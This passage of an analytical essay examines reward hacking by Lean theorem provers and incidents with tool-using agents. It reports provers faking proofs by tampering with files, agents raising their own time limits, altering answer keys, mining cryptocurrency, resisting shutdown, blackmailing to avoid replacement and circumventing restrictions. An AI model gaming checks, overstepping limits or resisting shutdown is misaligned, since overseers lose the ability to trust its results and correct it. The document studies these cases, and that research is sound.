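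Meituan wrote a program that parses the whole file and checks it for tampering, added it to the reward, and resumed training from step 80. Meituan then used 1,024 statements from the training set to compare a model from step 100 of the original run with one from step 96 of the repaired run.

| Checks applied | Cheating model, step 100 | Repaired model, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
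| The target theorem also matches | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The file also shows no tampering | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The cheating model was close to perfect by the old standard, but 713 of its 999 accepted proofs were fakes by the new one. It also produced far fewer real proofs than the repaired model, so the fakes had replaced some real proofs as well as adding to the total.

The scoring rule described earlier, which compares attempts at the same statement, helps explain the speed. Suppose the prover makes eight attempts at a hard statement, and only the one that cheats passes. The cheat scores +2.65 and each honest failure −0.38. An honest method gets this kind of reward only on statements it suits, but a way of tampering with the file may work on almost any statement. Once cheating is so common that each attempt passes 97.6% of the time, all eight will pass in about 82% of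 groups. The model learns nothing from those groups, because every attempt gets the same score, whether the proof is honest or fake.

By step 96, the repair had only partly worked. Of the 702 files from the repaired model that passed the old checks, 203 (29%) failed the new one. Such files had earned no reward since step 80, but the prover was still writing them. A strict parser may reject some harmless files, so some of the 203 may not be cheats. The comparison covers one run of each kind, on statements from the training set, and the two models had trained for slightly different numbers of steps. None of these limitations could plausibly explain the gap between 97.6% and 27.9%.

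### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A prover can also earn undeserved credit with a valid proof if the Lean statement doesn't match what its author meant. Rute and Zhu (2025) discuss a miniF2F problem that was mistranslated into Lean. Kimina-Prover failed to solve it, while DeepSeek's prover apparently exploited the mistake. Rute and Zhu also found benchmark problems with contradictory axioms, from which a prover can derive anything.

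Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such defects in 13 published variants of five widely used Lean benchmarks, containing about 10,000 problems. Many of their automated checks flag places where Lean's arithmetic differs from ordinary mathematics. For example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero in Lean, so 2 − 3 is 0, and a statement that relies on ordinary subtraction can change meaning without an error message. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. The software could certify a serious fault for 398 of them, such as a false statement or hypotheses that nothing could satisfy. More than half of the certified faults were in ProverBench, DeepSeek's own benchmark, and nearly all of those involved axioms in the problem files. The totals overstate the number of separate defects because several variants are copies of the same benchmark.

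Such defects can lower or raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 flawed statements that had been impossible to prove. DeepSeek's small prover then solved three of them, and Kimina's solved two. But provers scored lower on a corrected version of the benchmark ProofNet, because some of the original statements were weaker than the textbook exercises they came from.

This kind of error is much weaker evidence about a prover's goals than a false proof is. Harmonic's Aristotle solved Erdős problem 124 in a weaker formulation than Erdős intended. The result would have disappointed a person who cared about Erdős's question, but someone asked only to prove the Lean statement would have done what was asked. To learn about a prover's goals from such a case, researchers would have to give it the original question as well and see whether it pointed out the mismatch when it would be rewarded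 for staying silent.

The audit recommends that developers use repaired versions of Lean, list the axioms behind every proof, ban axioms from problem files and build the strictest available checks into the training reward. It also warns against marking unsolved problems with Lean's usual placeholder, because this adds the unproved statement to the facts a prover can cite. Another Lean keyword states a theorem without adding it.

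No single check is enough. The Lean community's comparator program allows only a conservative set of axioms and forbids some risky commands, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it doesn't address the bug in DeepSeek's case. Rute notes that a separate program for re-checking finished proofs would also have missed that bug when used alone, since Lean had never exported the theorem. Listing the theorem's axioms would have exposed the bug, if only by producing an error that the theorem didn't exist. The 203 rejected files suggest that a commenter in the same thread was right to advise laboratories to build the safest possible check into training from the start, despite some loss of performance, instead of trying to fix the problem after using a lot of compute.

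### What the cheating says about goals

There is no sign that acceptance gave either prover more time or better tools. If it had, even a prover that wanted theorems settled would have had a reason to submit a false proof. The two cases therefore count against the idea that rewarding proofs reliably teaches a concern for mathematical truth. They are consistent with a prover that wants its proof accepted in the current episode, and also with one that has no goal and repeats whatever has worked.

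A prover might want correct proofs but be mistaken about which proofs are correct. The commenter who called for safer checks also said that when a model uses an exploit, "as far as it is concerned it is outputting correct proofs". This is quite plausible for DeepSeek's small model, whose exploit is a combination of ordinary Lean commands that happens to fool the checker. It is less plausible for a prover that alters a theorem's surroundings, but still possible if the checker's acceptance is the only evidence of correctness it has ever had. One could test this by showing the prover one of its own false proofs, in a setting with no reward, and asking whether each step follows. If it identifies the gap but still submits such proofs when they earn reward, a mistaken idea of proof can't explain its behavior.

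The other complication is that the flawed checker trained the provers as well as revealing what they wanted. If Meituan's prover had some concern for truth at step 70, the next thirty steps rewarded it for acting against it. The results show that any such concern was too weak to survive this training, but not that it never existed. A cleaner experiment would train a prover with a sound checker, freeze its parameters, and only then introduce a flaw.

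Habit seems the better explanation for DeepSeek's small model. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 23 PutnamBench problems when it wrote Lean directly and 11 when it reasoned first, by DeepSeek's original count. For the large model, reasoning raised the total from 16 to 49. So the small model's surprising results came from the mode with the least room for planning. The small model also didn't use the trick everywhere. On one set of 200 physics problems, Vamshi and Yang found the pattern in attempts at only one problem, and none of those attempts compiled. They suggest that the model didn't know the material well enough to set the trick up, but a habit tied to certain kinds of proof state would also explain the result.

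Meituan's prover is harder to judge. It cheated in several different ways, as a system that wanted its proofs accepted might, but training would also have reinforced several separate tricks. It kept cheating after the reward stopped, which suggests habit, although it could only have learned about the new check through training. A good test would use the checker's documentation to describe an entirely new kind of flaw. A prover that wanted its proofs accepted could exploit the flaw on its first attempt, whereas one with only old habits would have no learned trick to use. The test could use the audit's impossible statements, because any accepted proof of one must be false.

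Neither case distinguishes a goal of immediate acceptance from a goal of reward over many episodes, because cheating appeared to bring no later penalty. Neither case is evidence of a goal about the wider world either. All the reported tricks were inside the Lean file, and nothing suggests that either prover wrote a file for any effect beyond the checker's verdict.

Evidence that a prover has a wider goal would have to come from a choice between a better chance of acceptance and some outside effect. Suppose a prover has two ways to get a file accepted, and the less reliable one also leaves extra processors running after the episode. A prover whose only goal was acceptance would choose the more reliable one. If it repeatedly chose the less reliable one, but stopped once the experimenters told it that the processors would be switched off anyway, that would be good evidence that it had a goal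 outside the file. The evidence would be stronger if the prover had never earned reward for anything similar.

### Whether learning to cheat spreads

A prover that cheats only in Lean is mainly a nuisance to mathematicians. Learning to cheat on proofs would be much more worrying if it changed how a system behaved elsewhere. Two experiments from 2025 found that learning to cheat had this effect on general language models, though neither involved formal proofs.

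In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic taught a pre-trained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, through either specially written documents or its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at about the same point began to do badly on tests of quite different behaviour. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning included plans to appear better behaved than it was.

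After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked with tools. Changing the instructions to present cheating as acceptable in that setting did more. The model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. The same tricks earned the same reward under both versions of the instructions, so the spread of misconduct depended largely on how the model interpreted cheating, and much less on the cheating itself.

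*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler method. The researchers collected over a thousand examples in which an assistant exploits a weak grading standard on a harmless task, for example by filling a piece of writing with words the grader will count. Models trained to imitate these examples, without any reinforcement learning, went on to exploit weak graders on new tasks. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers to about 12% of unrelated questions, in some cases imagining itself as a dictator, and in other tests it tried to avoid being shut down. But when the researchers trained GPT-4.1 only on the programming examples, in which the assistant writes code that just returns the answers the tests expect, they found no increase in misaligned answers to the unrelated questions.

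Both experiments made cheating easier for the model to recognise than it is in most training. Anthropic's model had read descriptions of the tricks before it used them, and the prompts in the other study explained how the grader worked. The experiments are good evidence that learning to cheat can spread to other behaviour, but they provide little evidence of how often this would happen when a model finds a flaw on its own.

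There are other reasons to doubt that the results carry over to formal proof. People have written a lot about programmers who rig their tests, nearly all of it disapproving, so a language model's training data often connects rigging tests with dishonesty. That data contains far less about provers that trigger an obscure fault in Lean. If DeepSeek's small model didn't recognize that its proofs were false, learning to write them gave it little reason to see itself as a cheat, much like the Anthropic model whose instructions made cheating acceptable. The effect could also be too small to notice in a system that writes only Lean, because it never has a chance to sabotage a project or answer questions about its goals.

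This reassurance is weaker for a prover that is also a general model. Meituan's prover can still converse, program and use tools, and it learned to disguise what its files proved. If its written reasoning described this as fooling the checker, the Anthropic result would be a reasonable guide to what might follow. The two models from steps 100 and 96 would make a good comparison because they come from the same starting point and differ mainly in whether cheating was rewarded. Researchers could ask both about their goals, give both the same programming tasks with a command line, and see whether the one that had learned to cheat in Lean behaved worse.

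## What research agents with tools have done

The false proofs that DeepSeek's and Meituan's provers wrote affected only the checking software, but those provers could affect little else. Developers now also give language models a command line and several hours to work on a research or mathematical task. Some of these agents have changed things nobody asked them to change, including their own time limits.

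There is now good evidence that agents affect things other than the output people asked for, but very little evidence that they do so for the sake of goals they would still have once the task was over. If a prover with an hour to finish a proof rented processors that would arrive in five minutes, it would be acting outside its task, but possibly only to finish the proof. Renting processors for tomorrow would suggest that it had a goal beyond the proof, because they would arrive too late to help with it.

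### Extra hours and diverted processors

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI and two universities built in 2024, uses language models to propose machine-learning experiments, run them and write up the results as papers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including one from the AI Scientist's developers.

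The AI Scientist's developers limited each run of its code to two hours. When one set of experiments took longer, the system edited the code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the experiments faster. In another case, its script kept launching new copies of itself until it crashed. The developers say such things happened "occasionally" in a project that produced hundreds of papers in about a week, but they don't give a count. They also say the system was trying to increase its chance of success, but this is their interpretation, and they don't quote the system stating that motive.

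An agent that wanted this experiment to finish would raise the limit. But programmers often do the same when a job overruns, and language models have read a lot of programmers' code, so habit explains it about as well. The crash looks more like a habit or an ordinary mistake, because a script that endlessly restarts itself doesn't finish anything. Neither event suggests that the system wanted computing time in general. The extra two hours were for an experiment already under way, and the developers don't describe any attempt to keep the machine once a paper was done.

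The same collection includes a case from mathematics. FunSearch is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes short programs, and an automatic process keeps and varies the ones that score best. It made progress on the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. According to one of the researchers, FunSearch also altered the stored answer that they used to check its results, which made that answer easier to match. Altering the answer was outside the requested output, but it required no more of a goal than the evolved circuit needed to become a radio, because the process kept whatever scored well, including a program that changed the answer.

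The case that most resembles the Riemann scenario happened during training at Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the teams that built the ROME model trained it to do software tasks with tools. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, and the developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. When they compared the firewall's records with the training logs, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was running code. The model had tried to reach parts of the internal network and had used some of the processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and its tasks didn't require it. The violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. The developers don't report how often they occurred or suggest a motive.

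Mining cryptocurrency uses up computing power, and in this case it took processors away from the model's own training. It would make sense as a way to get more computing power only if the model planned to spend the proceeds on it, and the developers report no such plan. So although the model diverted processors to a purpose nobody gave it, the developers' account doesn't show that this was the start of infrastructure profusion. They call the mining an "instrumental" side effect of training, but behaviour is instrumental only if it serves a goal, and they don't say what the goal was.

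A wish for acceptance in the current episode doesn't explain the mining either, since mining didn't help with the task. The most likely explanation is probably that reinforcement learning makes a model try many different outputs, and a model that has read about mining will occasionally produce the commands for it. If reward had then strengthened the habit, mining should have become more common as training went on. The lack of a clear pattern is only slight evidence against this, because no numbers were published. A longer-term goal would be more plausible if the logs showed the model saving the proceeds for later episodes.

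### Staying on to finish the problems

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether AI models resist being switched off, as Omohundro predicted goal-seeking systems would. A model had to request simple mathematics problems one at a time and solve them. Partway through, it received a warning that its next request would shut down its machine. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it prevented the shutdown and went on to answer more problems.

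In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses a later, 2026 version of the study that covers thirteen models. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger instruction, which gave shutdown priority over everything else, reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2%.

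Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different figure, with Grok 4's resistance to shutdown rising from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. The difference probably comes from where the instructions appeared. According to a short replication study published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, Palisade found more resistance when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing text a developer supplies, than when it was in the user's message. Resistance that came from a strong wish to stay on shouldn't depend so much on the wording and position of one sentence.

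Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argued in July 2025 that ambiguous instructions explained Palisade's first results. Palisade had told the models both to finish the problems and to let the machine shut down, without making clear which took priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times in each condition. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down.

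| What the researchers told Gemini | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing a shutdown | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown | 84% |
| That shutdown came before the problems, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after handing in its answers | 100% |

Under the strict count, the other 93% of runs in the first condition include sabotage but also runs in which the model tried to hand in its answers early or looked around first. When Gemini was instructed to allow the shutdown but didn't comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those runs, its reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in every run with the clearer instructions and in every run where the shutdown came after the task.

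The last condition in the table is the most useful for telling the four dispositions apart. A system that wanted reward in later episodes, or wanted mathematics done in general, would have a reason to avoid shutdown even after handing in its answers. A system that wanted acceptance in the present episode, or was simply following instructions, would have no reason to avoid it at that point. The models did not resist in any of the 1,000 runs, so the true rate of resistance in that setting is unlikely to be above about 0.3%. However, the models may have recognised that nothing was at stake, so neither resistance nor compliance in these tests is a reliable guide to what they would do if the shutdown mattered.

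The BlueDot study repeated part of this with o4-mini, using 100 runs per condition. The model resisted in about 15% of runs when instructed to allow the shutdown, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. It resisted in none of the runs with wording adapted from Rajamanoharan and Nanda's, although a true rate of 1% or 2% could easily produce no cases in 100 runs.

Palisade also found that some resistance remained when it gave clearer instructions. Live Science reports that Palisade's researchers considered ambiguity and survival behaviour as explanations, but thought that these "can't be the whole explanation". When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own test, it worked less well than their own. They accepted that models might have a mild preference for staying on, but thought this test was too sensitive to wording to measure one. Their view seems right. The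 results are good evidence that models will sometimes override a shutdown to finish a task, but poor evidence that they value staying on for its own sake.

Thorstad adds that the test involved no serious harm, that it was one study of one task, and that it was mostly Grok 4 that resisted after being told to comply. These are strong objections to using the study to predict a catastrophe, but they matter less for the narrower question of whether a system working on mathematics would ever interfere with its surroundings to finish its task, since several models did.

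In an Anthropic experiment set in a fictional company, most of the models tested blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, even when they had no assigned goal that the replacement would obstruct. This behavior is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. Anthropic's researchers couldn't tell how much of it came from a desire for self-preservation, how much from bad reasoning about the company's interests, and how much from suspicion of the set-up. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a different test, which looks for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. For example, a model might recommend replacing another system that is outdated, but oppose the same replacement when it is the outdated system itself.

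### Agents that run for days

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model sometimes got around restrictions in pursuit of its users' goals, and that OpenAI paused access until it had added safeguards. The same model had earlier disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, but OpenAI doesn't connect the incidents with that result or say how often they happened. The incidents fit a goal of completing the current task, but part of the explanation may simply be that the model forgot its instructions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them better behaved for longer.

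Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that OpenAI agents that attacked an outside company during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be driven mainly by a desire to understand how the evaluation would score them. That sounds like a wish for acceptance in the present episode. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to find out things that would help the others. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do this, so these agents look more like the systems discussed earlier that want reward for every copy. They may instead have helped because OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings. In either case, the agents were helping one another pass the evaluation, and there is no sign that they wanted computers for their own sake.

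### Whether reinforcement learning increases the tendency

We can't tell from these incidents whether training on reward made the behaviour more common. That requires comparing the same model at different stages of training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) makes this comparison with OLMo-3, an open model whose developers publish versions saved during training. The model's last training stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program can check whether an answer earns the reward. This resembles the training of a prover more closely than training on people's ratings does.

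Alparslan and colleagues measured how often each version showed behaviour that would follow from Omohundro's argument, including self-preservation, acquiring resources, deception and resisting oversight. The rate was 25.0% after supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It rose to 46.1% near step 200 of reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8% by the end. Between the first two measurements the model also learned from pairs of better and worse answers, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole rise. In a preliminary comparison, the rate for a version with 32 billion parameters fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end of reinforcement learning.

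If rewarding checkable answers steadily produced a desire for power, the finished model should have the highest rate, but it has the lowest of the three. This is the most direct evidence so far against the idea that such training reliably makes models seek resources. However, it comes from only one family of models, and the samples appear to be small. All five percentages match counts out of 76 test items, with 19, 35 and 9 showing the behaviour in the main comparison, and 27 and 17 in the larger model. If that is the sample size, each figure has a margin of error of roughly seven to eleven percentage points, and the fall in the larger model could be due to chance.

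The single rate also combines several kinds of behaviour, so it could fall while a model became less deceptive but more interested in processors. To learn about a prover's interest in processors, researchers would have to report resource-seeking separately and test it with processors the model could actually use. They would also have to test models whose training rewarded long projects, because the argument for goals about the world is strongest for those models.

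The jump near step 200 shows that testing a single version could mislead a researcher about the effect of reinforcement learning. The rate nearly doubled between the first two measurements, but by the last it had fallen to half its initial value. The peak may also be partly due to chance, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high.

### A lasting wish, or the same conclusion each time

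People who expect these systems to have goals limited to their tasks can point out that nearly all of these agents were trying to complete the task they had been given. Rohin Shah said in a podcast interview in June 2026 that developers train models with reinforcement learning on attempts that last a week at most. He therefore expects models to learn to grab short-term reward rather than develop the ambitious long-term goals that power-seeking would require. The AI Scientist's two extra hours and the models that stayed on to finish their problems are consistent with his view.

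A critic of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's conclusion argued that a system could behave in much the same way across sessions without a lasting wish. Even if its goals changed each time, it would do so if it worked out afresh in every session that staying on and having more resources would help with whatever it was doing. On this view, the shutdown results are what the theory of instrumental goals predicts, and the effect of clearer instructions shows only that current models give more weight to instructions than to this reasoning.

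Nanda accepted that the models had reasoned in this way about a particular task. But he distinguished between goals a model takes from its instructions and goals it keeps across settings. If developers can choose the goal each time, they can also state limits in ordinary language and tell the model that the limits come first. He thought this would make the worst kinds of long-term goals much easier to avoid.

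The critic is right that a system can do harm without a lasting goal, as with a myopic prover that takes hundreds of processors for one hour. But a series of separate tasks doesn't produce the Riemann catastrophe, because an agent whose only goal is to finish today's problem has no use for processors tomorrow. That limit offers less protection when a task lasts for months, as with longer episodes.

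For long projects, much depends on whether models obey limits stated in ordinary language. In a short test, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini obeyed them almost perfectly, but Grok 4 did so only when the wording was particularly strong. OpenAI's finding that models forget instructions during long runs is more worrying, because a six-month project would rely on those instructions for much longer. OpenAI improved its models' memory for instructions, so the forgetting looks more like a weakness that training can reduce than a goal that overrides instructions.

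None of these cases shows that a model had a lasting goal of getting more compute. Only ROME's mining used processors for something that could not have helped with the task, and nobody has reported that the model ended up with more processors as a result.

### What incident reports leave out

Published cases make behaviour like cryptocurrency mining look more common than it is, because developers rarely write about an agent that reached its time limit and stopped. They also leave out behaviour that nobody noticed. Alibaba's developers first learned of ROME's activity from a firewall rather than from their training measurements, so they might have missed a model that wasted processor time without causing unusual network traffic.

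Even a dramatic incident is hard to interpret without knowing how often such incidents happen. ROME's developers trained it on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks. If each attempt had a one-in-100,000 chance of including something as strange as cryptocurrency mining, a million attempts would produce about ten cases, even with no goal behind any of them. Those ten cases would be much stronger evidence of a goal if they all came from the last thousand attempts, or if the model had mined only when it expected to keep the proceeds.

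Reports also tend to be weakest on causes. The AI news site The Decoder reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, wants independent investigators to establish after incidents, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the agents' behaviour arose in training. They relied heavily on an AI model to analyse the records, and warn that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it studied.

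ROME's developers could use the training logs to help determine whether the model learned to mine from reward. They could compare the rewards for episodes that included mining with the rewards for other attempts at the same tasks. If the mining episodes scored no better, the model probably didn't learn to mine from reward. If they scored better, the developers could look for the reason, such as a flaw in the tests, fix it, and check whether the mining stopped.
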